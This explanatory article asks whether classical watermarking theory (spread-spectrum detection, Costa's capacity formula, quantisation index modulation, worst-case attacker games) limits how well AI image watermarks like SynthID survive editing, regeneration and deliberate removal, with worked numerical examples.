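# Do the classical trade-offs of watermarking limit how well AI image watermarks survive editing and regeneration?

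## What an image watermark is and what could limit it

An invisible image watermark is a slight, deliberate change to a picture that people do not notice but a matching program can detect. Engineers built the first ones in the 1990s, largely for copyright purposes. Companies that run image generators now use them to signal that a picture came from an AI model. By May 2026, Google counted more than 100 billion images and videos carrying its watermark, SynthID (Rijo, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, 2026).

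A watermark is useful only if it survives whatever happens to the image afterwards. Between 1997 and about 2008, researchers worked out the trade-offs between the length of the hidden message (the payload), the mark's invisibility, and its robustness to noise. In *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of how it built its system, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call the trade-off between robustness, quality and payload the most important one they faced. Whether the old formulas set a hard limit for present-day watermarks depends on what happens to an image between its generation and the check for a watermark.

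### One picture, from generator to detector

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded high street, meaning to post it as news. The generator, a neural network, creates a picture called the *host image*. A second program, the *embedder*, changes the host very slightly to produce the marked version. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT images carry both a SynthID mark and metadata, a note about the file's origin stored next to the pixels. Metadata can hold more detail than the mark, but platforms and editing programs often remove it. The mark remains when this happens because it is in the pixels themselves.

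The changes the embedder makes usually depend on a *key*, a secret string of bits that it shares with the detector. In their survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the algorithm may become public and that only the key has to stay secret. Some schemes have no separate key. If the embedder and detector in such a scheme are trained neural networks, their weights have to stay private instead.

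The *payload* is the number of message bits that the mark carries. A zero-bit mark can only be present or absent, while a multi-bit mark can identify the generator, the customer or the user account. SynthID-O, the variant that Google DeepMind offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. That is roughly 1,900 pixels per bit, so the signal at any one pixel can be tiny.

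Engineers commonly measure how tiny with *PSNR*, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which scores the pixel-by-pixel closeness of two images in decibels. One takes the difference between the images at every pixel, squares it and averages the squares to get the mean squared error, or MSE. Then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where 255 is the top of the usual brightness scale. A higher score means a closer match. At 42 dB the MSE is about 4.1, so the typical change is about 2 grey levels out of 255, and every drop of 6 dB doubles that change. PSNR is easy to compute and rather crude. When Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings for each of several watermarks, two marks with strong automatic scores did poorly with people, because the scores missed small but obvious blemishes.

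Someone then posts the picture to a social network, which recompresses it to save space and crops it to fit the page. Another user removes a shop sign with an AI editor, which redraws the whole street in the process. The editor may add its own watermark. Google Photos has done so since February 2025 for pictures changed with its Reimagine tool, although some edits are too small for SynthID to label, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). The resulting file may hold remains of the first watermark, a new second one, both or neither.

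The *detector* gets only this last file, without the host image or the prompt to compare it against, which Gowal and colleagues call blind detection. It computes a score (in the oldest designs, a correlation between the picture and a secret pattern) and compares the score with a threshold. Google's public detector then reports either that it detected a watermark or that it did not. Rijo reports that a positive answer means an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the picture, so it would not distinguish the invented flood from a real one that somebody retouched with such a model.

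A negative result is even less conclusive, because the detector cannot tell whether the picture came from a generator that adds no readable mark or the mark has worn away. In 2026 an AI-made hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread across platforms as screenshots, and its mark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This shows that a mark can survive real-world sharing, but a hoax whose mark had vanished would have produced no such article, so the case is weak evidence of how often marks survive.

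### False alarms

Everything above depends on where the designer sets the detection threshold. The *false-alarm probability* is the chance that the detector reports a mark in an unmarked image. Lowering the threshold catches more damaged marks but also flags more unmarked images, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside its false-alarm probability. Gowal and colleagues ran their tests at 0.1%. Google counts about a million verification requests a day, and a million unmarked images at that rate would produce about a thousand false alarms. Google concedes that its public detector can report a mark in unmarked files in very rare cases, but Rijo found no published rate.

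In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector. If the denials were right, the labels were false alarms. But the people who posted the images could have been mistaken, since retouching a photo with AI on a phone can leave a genuine watermark.

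Longer payloads make the problem harder. To trace a picture to one of many users, the detector compares the bits it recovers with every user's identifier, and each comparison adds a chance of an accidental match. Cao and colleagues give the example of Stable Signature, a 2023 watermark with a 48-bit payload. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips, requiring at least 41 matching bits keeps false alarms below one in a million with a single identifier on file. With a thousand identifiers, at least 44 bits must match to stay below that rate, so damage to the picture can flip only four bits, instead of seven, before detection fails. Gowal and colleagues add that real bits usually do not behave like fair coin flips, so they set their thresholds by running the detector on large collections of unmarked pictures.

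### Marks added afterwards and marks in the seed

The embedder in the flooded-street example works on a finished picture, so its mark is a *post-hoc watermark*. SynthID is also of this type. Cao and colleagues list it among marks made during generation, but its developers say explicitly that they add it afterwards. One post-hoc embedder and detector can serve any generator, including those of other firms. The public detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page. The drawback is that the embedder must alter a finished picture.

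A *seed-based watermark* is added much earlier. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A seed-based scheme arranges the starting noise in a pattern. Tree-Ring, which pioneered the approach, uses concentric rings in the noise's frequency spectrum. The detector runs the diffusion process approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. Tree-Ring is a zero-bit mark, but later schemes carry 256 bits, and one carries up to 2,500.

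With a seed-based mark, there is no unmarked original, or host image, to compare the marked picture with, so PSNR can't be computed. Researchers judge quality across whole collections of pictures instead. Some of these schemes provably leave the distribution of the starting noise unchanged, which no post-hoc embedder can match. But the detector needs a suitable diffusion model and has to run it backwards for every picture it checks, which is a heavy burden if, as Gowal and colleagues expect, detectors will one day check most of what people share on the web. Stable Signature belongs to a family between post-hoc and seed-based marks, in which the designer retrains part of the generator so that all its output carries the mark.

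Post-hoc watermarks, which are added after an image is generated, are not always fragile. Across 30 everyday edits, each at its harshest setting, the SynthID-O detector still found 99.72% of marks at a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, and the next best post-hoc method found 83.37%. Cao and colleagues think post-hoc marks are inherently fragile because they are not part of the generation process. Regeneration and deliberate attacks, which these edits did not include, are the tests that would settle this.

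### Four ways to damage a mark

*Value edits* change pixel values without moving the pixels. The usual examples are compression, added noise and contrast changes, and these edits most closely resemble the noise in the classical theory.

*Geometric edits* such as crops, rotations and resizing move the pixels. The detector may then miss a mark that is almost undamaged, because it looks for each piece of the pattern in the wrong place. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, the detector for StegaStamp, a learned watermark from 2020, found every mark after the harshest added noise but only about 15% of marks after the harshest geometric edits.

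*Regeneration* passes the picture through a generative model that reduces it to a compact description and draws a new picture from that. The street, the water and the parked cars remain, but much of the fine pixel detail is new, so a mark carried by the old detail may be lost. An attacker can regenerate a picture on purpose to remove the mark, but the user who wanted the shop sign gone did so without knowing there was one.

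*Adversarial removal* means changing an image specifically to make the watermark detector fail. The changes can be very small because the attacker makes them where they affect the detector most. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows, from a handful of watermarked images to the detector's full internals. EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, reports that tools claiming to remove SynthID are already in circulation.

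*Robustness* is a mark's ability to survive processing that doesn't target the mark, and *security* is its resistance to an adversary who studies the scheme. Usage varies. Cao and colleagues, for example, count deliberate removal under robustness and reserve security mainly for forgery and the theft of secrets. For questions about limits, it is more useful to distinguish damage that depends on the mark from damage that doesn't, because the mathematics differs between the two.

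Watermark tests have also broadened over time. The benchmark paper *WARP* (2026) traces this change from an early proposal by Kutter and Petitcolas to WAVES in 2024. The early proposal covered compression, geometric changes, filtering and noise. WAVES added regeneration and adversarial attacks but tried them on only three watermarks. The classical theory developed alongside the older tests.

### Three things a "bound" can mean

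People who say that watermarks have a fundamental limit may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one may not be relevant to the others.

A *payload ceiling* is a limit on how many bits a mark can carry at a given mark strength and attack strength. Gowal and colleagues treat watermark design as an optimisation problem, in which the designer chooses an embedder and a detector that make as few errors as possible, averaged over a set of expected edits, while keeping the distance between the host and marked images below a fixed allowance. The problem gets easier with a larger allowance and harder with harsher edits or longer payloads. Classical theory adds a maximum payload, the *capacity*, that no embedder and detector can reliably exceed. The optimisation doesn't give this maximum, and SynthID-O's 136 bits show only that a payload of 136 bits is possible. A zero-bit mark has a similar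 limit on how low the probability of a missed detection can be at a fixed false-alarm probability.

A *damage floor* is the least change that an attacker must make to a marked picture before the detector fails. Cao and colleagues define removal as a search for this smallest change. If it were large, removing the mark would also ruin the picture. But a post-hoc mark can always be removed invisibly, because undoing the embedder's change restores the host image, and the embedder kept that change too small to see. The mark is protected because the attacker doesn't know the host or the key, so a useful damage floor has to describe how much an attacker without that knowledge must change the picture.

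A *cost floor* is a lower limit on the knowledge or computing power an attacker needs. The builders of deployed systems make modest claims about it. Gowal and colleagues regard perfect security as impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders computationally infeasible at scale. Google's public detector has daily limits and its terms ban bulk checking, which slows down anyone trying to learn from its answers. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prove a cost floor. For some seed-based marks, cryptographic proofs show that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked noise from ordinary noise, but an attacker who cannot detect a mark may still destroy it.

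The classical theory sets a maximum payload and a minimum amount of damage, but barely covers how much computation is needed. Both limits assume that the attack is noise of a known strength that does not depend on the secret pattern, and that every pixel stays in place. They also assume that one pixel-by-pixel measure sets the *distortion budget*, the amount of change allowed, for both embedder and attacker, and that a single designer controls both the embedder and the detector. The social network's compression of the flooded street image comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but its crop moves the pixels. The AI editor changes pixel values far more than any such budget would allow, yet the street looks the same to viewers. A determined forger would aim the noise at the secret pattern. The file may also end up with marks from two companies that never agreed on who should read them.

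## Spread-spectrum embedding and correlation detection

Classical watermarking theory starts from *spread-spectrum* radio, in which a transmitter spreads a short message over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, so each frequency carries very little of the signal. A receiver that has the spreading pattern can recombine the pieces. *A Secure Robust Digital Image Watermark* (O'Ruanaidh and Pereira, 1998) credits Tirkel and Osborne with first noting that this technique could hide a watermark in an image. *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) then gave it its classic form, which is simple enough that a few lines of algebra show its limits.

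Earlier methods had mostly put the mark where nobody would notice it. One common choice was the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness, which is worth a single grey level. Anything that scrambles those digits erases the mark without visibly harming the picture. Marks in the finest detail are also fragile, because blurring and compression discard that detail first. Cox and colleagues concluded instead that a robust mark belongs in the parts of the picture that matter most to a viewer. Viewers also notice changes there, so the embedder has to spread the mark thinly over many of those parts.

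### The 1997 scheme, step by step

The embedder first computes the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of the whole image. The DCT expresses the image as a sum of cosine waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine ripples, and gives each wave a *coefficient* that measures how much of it the image contains. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 262,144 coefficients, as many as it has pixels, and the inverse transform recovers the image from them.

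The embedder then picks the largest coefficients, for instance the top 1,000, leaving out the one for average brightness. In most photographs these are low-frequency coefficients, which carry the broad shapes, so damaging them badly also damages the picture.

The embedder then draws the secret pattern, a list of random numbers w₁ to w₁₀₀₀, one for each chosen coefficient, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A list of plus and minus ones would be simpler, but much less robust when several people combine differently marked copies of the same image.

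The embedder adds the pattern by the rule

x′ᵢ = xᵢ (1 + α wᵢ),

where xᵢ is the original coefficient and α sets the strength. The first implementation used α = 0.1, according to Liu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *Multimedia Fingerprinting Forensics for Traitor Tracing*, so a typical coefficient changes by about a tenth of its size. Cox, Kilian and Shamoon (2006), in *Method and system for inserting a spread spectrum watermark into multimedia data*, their European patent, explain why the change is proportional. Adding 100 to a coefficient of a million may be too little to establish a mark, while adding 100 to a coefficient of 10 would distort it unacceptably. The inverse transform then produces the marked image.

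To look for the mark, the detector transforms the suspect picture in the same way and subtracts the coefficients of the original, unmarked image. This detector therefore needs the original. Dividing each difference by αxᵢ leaves an estimate w* of the pattern, more or less damaged, and the detector scores how similar it is to the true one:

sim(w, w*) = (w · w*) / √(w* · w*).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If the picture never held the pattern w, the score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it almost always lies between −3 and 3. A threshold of 3 gives a false-alarm probability of about one in a thousand, and a threshold of 6 about one in a billion. A perfectly recovered pattern of 1,000 numbers scores about √1000, or 32, so an attack has to bring the score below 6 before a detector with that threshold misses the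 mark.

The false-alarm figure holds for any picture whose maker had no access to the pattern, because it relies on the randomness of w and needs no model of what photographs look like. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the trained networks in present-day watermarks, so Google DeepMind's team has to measure its false alarms.

### What the early tests measured

The American patent *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* (2001) describes trials on an image. The inventors compressed the marked image with JPEG at 10% quality, which did visible damage, and then at 5%. They also shrank it to half its width and height and enlarged it again, which loses 75% of the data. The score stayed well above chance after both compression and resizing. The mark also survived printing, photocopying, scanning at 300 dots per inch and rescaling to 256 by 256 pixels, but the score rose well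 above chance only after the inventors subtracted the average from the recovered numbers and kept just their signs.

Detection in these trials relied heavily on the original image. In the cropping test, only the central quarter of the image remained, and the inventors filled in the rest with pixels from the unmarked original before running the detector. For rotated or stretched images, they suggest matching a few points by hand between the original and the copy, then undoing the distortion. A detector that has only a cropped copy from a social network cannot use either method.

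In two more trials, the inventors marked one image five times in succession, and they averaged five copies that each carried a different mark, as customers might do if they pooled their copies to hide which of them had leaked the image. Both times they compared the result with 1,000 random patterns, and the five true ones stood out clearly. The similarity formula explains why. The recovered pattern is roughly proportional to the sum of five independent patterns, so with no other damage each one scores about 1000/√5000, or 14. With K marks, each scores about √(1000/K). Because the score falls this slowly, marks of this type can coexist in one image, at least while one owner holds all the patterns. Averaging five copies is a mild test of collusion, however. Liu and colleagues, in their book on the subject, warn that a small coalition can defeat a badly designed set of marks.

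They also report scores for a scheme close to the 1997 one. A 512 by 512 test photograph marked at a PSNR of 42.88 dB scored 13.5, against 1.3 for the unmarked picture. JPEG compression lowered the score to 12.4 at 70% quality and to 8.3 at 30%, still above a threshold of 6. Shifting the picture five pixels sideways barely changed the score, because the mark was in a property of the image that such shifts don't affect. But rotating the picture by one degree lowered the score to 1.1, and shrinking it by 5% lowered it to 0.6, no better than for an unmarked picture. As with other geometric edits, the pattern is still there but no longer lines up with the detector's copy, so the products cancel.

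### Why tiny changes add up

*Digital Watermarking*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Kalker, 2007), introduces spread spectrum with Patchwork, a 1995 method even simpler than the 1997 scheme. The embedder splits the pixels at random into two halves, brightens every pixel in the first half by one grey level and darkens every pixel in the second by one. No single pixel reveals the mark, but the detector knows the split and can compare the average brightness of the two halves. In a 512 by 512 picture whose pixels vary by about 50 levels, chance alone makes the averages differ by about 0.2. The mark makes them differ by 2, ten times as much.

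The general case works in the same way. Suppose the detector receives N numbers yᵢ, which are either pure noise nᵢ or noise plus the mark, nᵢ + wᵢ. From here on wᵢ stands for the change actually made to the i-th number, with its strength included. The noise values are independent of one another and of the mark, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The detector multiplies each number by the matching entry of the pattern and adds up the products:

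T = y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + y_N w_N.

Write ‖w‖ for the length of the pattern, the square root of w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N². When there is no mark, T has mean 0, because the noise is as likely to agree with the pattern as to oppose it, and its standard deviation is σ‖w‖. When the mark is present, every product gains an extra wᵢ², which is never negative. The mean of T rises to ‖w‖² and its spread stays the same. The *detectability index* is the distance between the two means divided by that spread:

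d′ = ‖w‖² / (σ‖w‖) = ‖w‖ / σ.

Since ‖w‖ equals √N times the typical (root-mean-square) change per component, d′ also equals √N × (typical change) / σ. The mark's contributions all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to N, while the noise partly cancels and grows only as √N. With a typical change of 2 levels and noise of 20 levels, one pixel gives a d′ of 0.1, which is too low to be useful. A hundred pixels give 1, and ten thousand give 10.

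The index d′ and the detector's threshold together determine both error rates. A detector with its threshold t standard deviations above the mean score for unmarked images raises false alarms with probability Q(t) and misses marks with probability Q(d′ − t), where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Lowering both rates at once requires a larger d′.

The formula depends on the mark only through its total energy, so the embedder can use four times as many components and halve the change in each. This keeps d′ the same and makes the mark less visible at any one place. If the noise differs between components, the best detector gives more weight to the less noisy ones, and d′ becomes the square root of the sum of wᵢ²/σᵢ². This supports the advice to use the large, low-frequency coefficients, where σᵢ is small because compression is harshest on fine detail.

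The correlation detector is optimal when the noise is Gaussian, independent across components and equally strong in all of them. The derivation also requires the noise to be independent of the pattern w, because otherwise the noise terms don't cancel. An attacker who knows the pattern can break that condition by subtracting it. The scheme protects well against added noise from an attacker who doesn't know the pattern, because that attacker has to disturb every component that might hold part of the mark.

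### One image in numbers

In a 512 by 512 grey image, a watermark with a PSNR of 42 dB typically changes each pixel by 2.03 grey levels, so the pattern's length (its Euclidean norm) is 512 × 2.03, or about 1,037. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels to every pixel lowers the PSNR to about 22 dB and makes the picture plainly grainy.

If the detector has the original image and subtracts it, only noise with a standard deviation of 20 remains, and d′ is 1037/20, or about 52. Without the original, the image itself adds noise. If its pixels have a standard deviation of 50 and behave like independent noise for the detector, the combined standard deviation is √(50² + 20²), or about 54, and d′ drops to about 19.

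A detection score of 19 is still ample for a zero-bit mark. A detector with its threshold at 6 would miss half the marks if the score fell to 6, but that would take added noise of about 165 levels on a 0–255 scale, which would leave hardly anything of the picture.

The simplest way to embed a payload of B bits is to give each bit its own share of the pixels, adding the pattern there for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. The detector correlates each share separately and reads the bit from the sign of the result. Each bit has only 1/B of the energy, so its d′ is the full d′ divided by √B, and the probability of misreading it is Q of this smaller d′. The figures for this image are as follows.

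| Payload (bits) | d′ per bit, with the original | Bits read wrongly | d′ per bit, without the original | Bits read wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | practically none | 19 | practically none |
| 16 | 13 | practically none | 4.8 | under 1 in a million |
| 64 | 6.5 | under 1 in a billion | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 256 | 3.2 | 0.06% | 1.2 | 11% |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 5% | 0.6 | 27% |

With 256 bits and without the original image, about 29 bits come out wrong, and the chance of reading the whole message correctly is practically zero. At 136 bits, the payload of Google's SynthID-O, this simple scheme would misread about 5% of the bits. Error-correcting codes can correct errors like these by using some of the bits for redundancy, and the capacity is the limit on how much message can remain after that.

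The table illustrates the three-way trade-off. Reducing the error rate of a 256-bit mark from 11% to 0.8% requires doubling the d′ per bit. The table shows that cutting the payload to 64 bits would do this. A designer who wants to keep all 256 bits could instead double the strength of the mark, but this would lower the PSNR by 6 dB and raise the typical change from 2 grey levels to 4. Less noise would hardly help a detector that doesn't have the original image. Even removing the added noise entirely would raise the overall d′ only from 19 to 21, because most of the interference comes from the image itself.

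O'Ruanaidh and Pereira use a better way to pack a message than separate shares. They represent each 8-bit symbol by one of 256 random patterns and add up the patterns for all the symbols, and the detector finds the best match for each position. Their example message, "This is a watermark", has 19 characters, or 152 bits. They also observe that a shorter message is more likely to be recovered.

### Host interference

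The loss from 52 to 19 is due to *host interference*. To a detector without the original, the host image is noise, and usually the strongest noise present. Keeping the originals avoids this. That is reasonable for a film studio that wants to know which customer leaked a copy, and Liu and colleagues assume it for much of their book. It works badly elsewhere because someone has to store every original and find the right one for each suspect picture, which is hardly practical for billions of generated images. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira called detection with the original very robust but of little practical use. They also pointed out that in an ownership dispute, a cheat can construct a false "original" that makes the true one appear to carry the cheat's own mark.

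A detector can reduce host interference somewhat on its own. The worked example treated the host as independent noise, which is too pessimistic because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are much alike. Before correlating, a detector can filter out the part of each pixel that can be predicted from its neighbours, leaving a host far weaker than 50 levels. But this mainly helps marks in fine detail, which compression removes. The 1997 scheme deliberately puts its mark in the largest coefficients, where the host is strongest. At each of them the host is about ten times as large as the mark, so without the original, d′ would be roughly √1000/10, or 3, even for an unedited picture. With the threshold at 3, the detector would miss nearly half of all marks. The scheme's good results therefore depend on the original much more than its step-by-step description suggests.

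Host interference is better dealt with at the embedder, which has exact access to the host. Plain spread spectrum makes little use of that access because it adds a pattern drawn without reference to the image. An embedder that adapts to the host can choose the change so that the resulting image carries the message. In the simplest example, odd-even embedding, the embedder moves a pixel to the nearest even value to send a 0 and to the nearest odd value to send a 1. The detector only checks whether the value it receives is odd or even, so the pixel's original value causes no interference.

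The method is very fragile on single pixels. With a coarser grid at the same 42 dB, the permitted values would be about 3.5 grey levels apart, and noise of more than half that distance would flip the bit. Combining the method with spreading makes it more robust. The embedder takes a weighted sum over 1,024 pixels, with weights of plus or minus 1/32 in a secret order, and applies the odd-even rule to the sum. Changes of about 2 levels per pixel can shift the sum by about 65 if they all push it in the same direction, while independent noise of 20 levels per pixel shifts it by only about 20. The permitted values can therefore be about 112 apart, so noise must shift the sum by more than 56, nearly three standard deviations, to cause an error. This happens in about 0.5% of cases.

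For 256 bits in the same image with the same distortion and noise, plain spread spectrum without the original gets 11% of the bits wrong, the adaptive scheme about 0.5%, and a detector that has the original 0.06%. Adapting to the host recovers most of the loss, and with ideal codes a host that the embedder knows does not reduce capacity at all. The advantage shrinks as the attack gets stronger, because removing the host from the sum gains little once the attack noise is much larger than the host. According to Kalker, plain spread spectrum comes close to the best possible rate when the mark is weak compared with the attack noise, and falls behind when it is strong.

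Later schemes that had to work without the original image, such as Broken Arrows, a zero-bit scheme from 2008, adopted the adaptive principle. The neural embedders in current post-hoc watermarks also take the host image as input, so training can teach them to fit each change to the picture. Seed-based marks face a different difficulty. The designer chooses the starting noise, so no unknown picture interferes with the pattern, but the detector makes errors when it runs the generator backwards.

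## The capacity formula and the assumptions behind it

A radio transmitter normally cannot know what interference its signal will meet, but a watermark embedder already has the host image, which causes most of the interference. In *Writing on dirty paper*, Costa (1983) worked out the capacity of a channel whose interference the transmitter knows, years before anyone applied the result to images. Miller, Cox and Doërr credit Chen, then at MIT, with bringing it to the attention of watermarking researchers.

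### Costa's formula

Costa compared the problem to writing on paper that already has spots on it. The writer sees the spots, but a reader cannot tell them from ink. In watermarking terms, the detector receives, for every sample (a pixel, or one coefficient of a transform),

y = s + x + z,

where s is the host, x is the embedder's change and z is the noise that the attack adds. All three follow bell curves and are independent from sample to sample. The host has variance σ². The mean squared size of the embedder's change is D₁, the same quantity as the MSE in the PSNR formula, and the attack's is D₂.

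If neither side knows the host, it is just more noise, and the capacity in bits per sample is

C = ½ log₂(1 + D₁/(σ² + D₂)).

If the embedder knows the host, the capacity rises to

C = ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂).

The host variance σ² does not appear in the second formula. The same formula gives the capacity when the detector has the original and can subtract it, so in this model keeping the originals does not increase the largest possible payload.

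The earlier example, a 512 by 512 image marked at 42 dB, has 262,144 samples and D₁ = 4.10. An attack that changes the marked image to a PSNR of 30 dB has D₂ = 65. The ratio D₁/D₂ is 0.063, and the capacity is 0.044 bits per sample, or about 11,600 bits for the whole image. At 20 dB, D₂ is 650 and the capacity is about 1,190 bits. If the host has a standard deviation of 50 levels, an embedder that ignores it could send at most about 300 bits at 30 dB and 250 bits at 20 dB.

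When the mark is much weaker than the attack noise, the total capacity is close to 0.72 × d′², where d′ is computed for a detector that has the original image. Payload, visibility and robustness then trade off at a fixed rate. The payload falls to a tenth if the attack energy rises tenfold or the mark energy falls to a tenth.

### Why the host costs nothing

The embedder has many ways to send the same message and picks one that suits the host image. It does not cancel the host, because that would take changes of about 50 levels per pixel and it is limited to about 2.

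In Costa's scheme, the embedder and detector share a very large list of codewords, each a random pattern as long as the image. The list is divided into groups, one for each possible message. To send a message, the embedder searches that message's group for a codeword v close to αs, a scaled-down copy of the host s, and adds the difference x = v − αs to the host. The detector scales the image it receives by the same α, finds the nearest codeword in the whole list and reports the message for that codeword's group.

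The detector's error in this search is

v − αy = (x + αs) − α(s + x + z) = (1 − α)x − αz.

The host cancels out of the error. The error's variance is smallest when α = D₁/(D₁ + D₂), where it equals D₁D₂/(D₁ + D₂). Dividing D₁ by this variance gives 1 + D₁/D₂, and half the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the capacity, ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂).

A stronger host has two effects that cancel exactly. The embedder needs more codewords per group to be sure of finding a match, but the codewords also spread over a wider range of values, so the detector can tell more of them apart. For the 42 dB mark and the 30 dB attack, however, every message needs a group of roughly 2 to the power of 217,000 codewords. Eggers, Bäuml and Girod note in *Digital Watermarking facing Attacks by Amplitude Scaling and Additive White Noise* (2002) that a list of the size Costa's scheme requires is impractical to store or search.

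### Quantisation index modulation on one pixel

Chen and Wornell (2001), in *Quantization Index Modulation*, replaced the random list with a rule that a program can compute. Quantising a number means rounding it to the nearest point on a fixed grid. In quantisation index modulation (QIM), the message determines which of several grids the embedder rounds to. The odd-even rule is the simplest example.

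Suppose the grid for a 0 has points at 0, 8, 16 and so on, and the grid for a 1 has points at 4, 12, 20 and so on. A pixel with value 101 becomes 104 to send a 0 and 100 to send a 1. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ causes a mean squared change of Δ²/12, which is 5.3 here and gives a PSNR of about 41 dB. The nearest points of the two grids are 4 levels apart, so the detector reads the bit correctly as long as noise moves the pixel by less than 2 levels.

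The grids show all three sides of the trade-off. More grids carry a larger payload, wider spacing within each grid causes more distortion, and greater distance between grids makes the watermark more robust.

Chen and Wornell then improve on plain rounding with a method they call distortion compensation. The embedder doubles the spacing of both grids but moves the pixel only halfway to its grid point. The points for a 0 are now at multiples of 16, and the points for a 1 are halfway between them. The pixel at 101 moves to 98.5 for a 0 (halfway to 96) and to 102.5 for a 1 (halfway to 104). The mean squared change is still 5.3, but the grids are now 8 levels apart instead of 4.

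The pixel no longer sits exactly on a grid point, and the detector has to treat the remaining distance as noise. Even so, if the attack noise is as strong as the mark, the squared distance between the grids rises from 3 times the total noise to 6 times. The best fraction of the distance to move the pixel is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), which is Costa's α. For the 30 dB attack it is about 6%, so the grid points are very far apart and a single pixel carries almost no information about the message. Chen and Wornell prove that with ideal long codes this method reaches Costa's capacity.

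A simple embedder that spreads each bit over many pixels and uses no error-correcting code needs about 23 times the mark energy of the ideal, or 13.6 dB more, to keep errors to one bit in a million. Against the 30 dB attack, the image would then carry about 500 bits instead of 11,600. Chen and Wornell found that practical codes and distortion compensation fairly easily recover about 6 dB of this gap, which would raise the payload to around 2,000 bits.

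Lin, Cox and colleagues report that QIM is commonly criticized for being very sensitive to changes in brightness scale. In the example with a spacing of 8, brightening the picture by 4% moves a pixel from 104 to about 108, a point on the other grid, which flips the bit. The correlation detector in plain spread spectrum is barely affected, because all of its products grow by the same 4%. A QIM detector that can estimate the scaling factor can divide it out, but Eggers and colleagues show that doing this to a dimmed picture also amplifies any noise the attack added after dimming.

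### An attacker who picks the worst channel

The noise in Costa's model is independent of the image, but an attacker can study the watermarking scheme before trying to remove the mark. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) therefore defines capacity as the value of a game between the party hiding the message and the attacker. *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* (Cohen and Lapidoth, 2002) solves such a game for a normally distributed host signal and distortion measured by squared error, under rules that favour the attacker.

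Only the key is secret. The attacker receives one marked image and may use any computation to alter it, as long as the mean squared change stays within D₂. The detector must then read the message without knowing which attack was used. A payload counts as achievable only if the chance of a wrong reading shrinks to zero as images get larger, whichever permitted attack is used.

If the attacker may only add noise that doesn't depend on the image, the capacity is again Costa's ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂), so normally distributed noise is the most damaging noise of this kind. The strongest attack also reduces the image's contrast. It multiplies every deviation from the average by c = 1 − D₂/A, where A is the variance of the marked image, and then adds noise of variance c × D₂. Ideal lossy compression does the same damage to a normally distributed image.

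At 20 dB in the running example, c is about 0.74. A detector that restores the contrast faces noise with a standard deviation of about 30 levels, instead of 25 from an attack with the same budget that only adds noise. Cohen and Lapidoth's capacity is

C = max over A of ½ log₂(1 + (D₁ − ρ²/σ²)(1 − D₂/A)/D₂), with ρ = (A − σ² − D₁)/2.

The embedder chooses A and can raise it by using part of its allowance to increase the picture's contrast. That part, ρ²/σ², carries no message, but it makes the picture harder for an attack to obscure. At ordinary attack strengths, the best choice is to use almost none of the allowance this way.

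Moulin and O'Sullivan's initial result fixed A at σ² + D₁, which is slightly below the best choice. According to Cohen and Lapidoth, their updated version agrees with the formula above. A variant of the game counts the attacker's distortion from the unmarked host, and Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2003), in *Data hiding capacity analysis for real images*, give its capacity as

C = ½ log₂(1 + (D₁/(D₂ − D₁)) × (1 − D₂/σ²))

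for D₂ between D₁ and σ², and zero above σ². The table gives the total capacity in bits for the 42 dB mark in 262,144 samples, with a host standard deviation of 50 levels.

| Attack strength | Host ignored, added noise | Costa, added noise | Worst attack, measured from the marked image | Worst attack, measured from the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 300 | 11,600 | 11,300 | 12,000 |
| 20 dB | 250 | 1,190 | 880 | 890 |
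| 15 dB | 170 | 380 | 70 | 70 |
| 13 dB | 130 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

At 30 dB, an attacker gains little by shrinking the contrast, because the allowed distortion is small compared with the picture. At 15 dB, the same attack leaves less than a fifth of the capacity given by Costa's formula.

Cohen and Lapidoth's capacity is zero when D₂ is at least (σ + √D₁)², which in the example is 2,707, a PSNR of about 13.8 dB. At that distortion, the attacker can replace the image with a flat grey rectangle. The squared distance from the marked image to the rectangle is the marked image's variance, A, which the embedder cannot raise above (σ + √D₁)² even by using all its allowed distortion to increase contrast. The rectangle is the same whatever the message was, so this attack defeats every code and key. When the attacker's distortion is measured from the unmarked host, capacity reaches zero at σ², here 2,500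 or about 14.2 dB.

Below that point, the theory favors the designer because some payload survives any attack that doesn't completely destroy the image. Cohen's thesis, *Information Theoretic Analysis of Watermarking Systems*, states the aim as forcing the attacker to effectively destroy the data to remove the mark. The result achieves that aim only if squared error is a fair measure of destruction.

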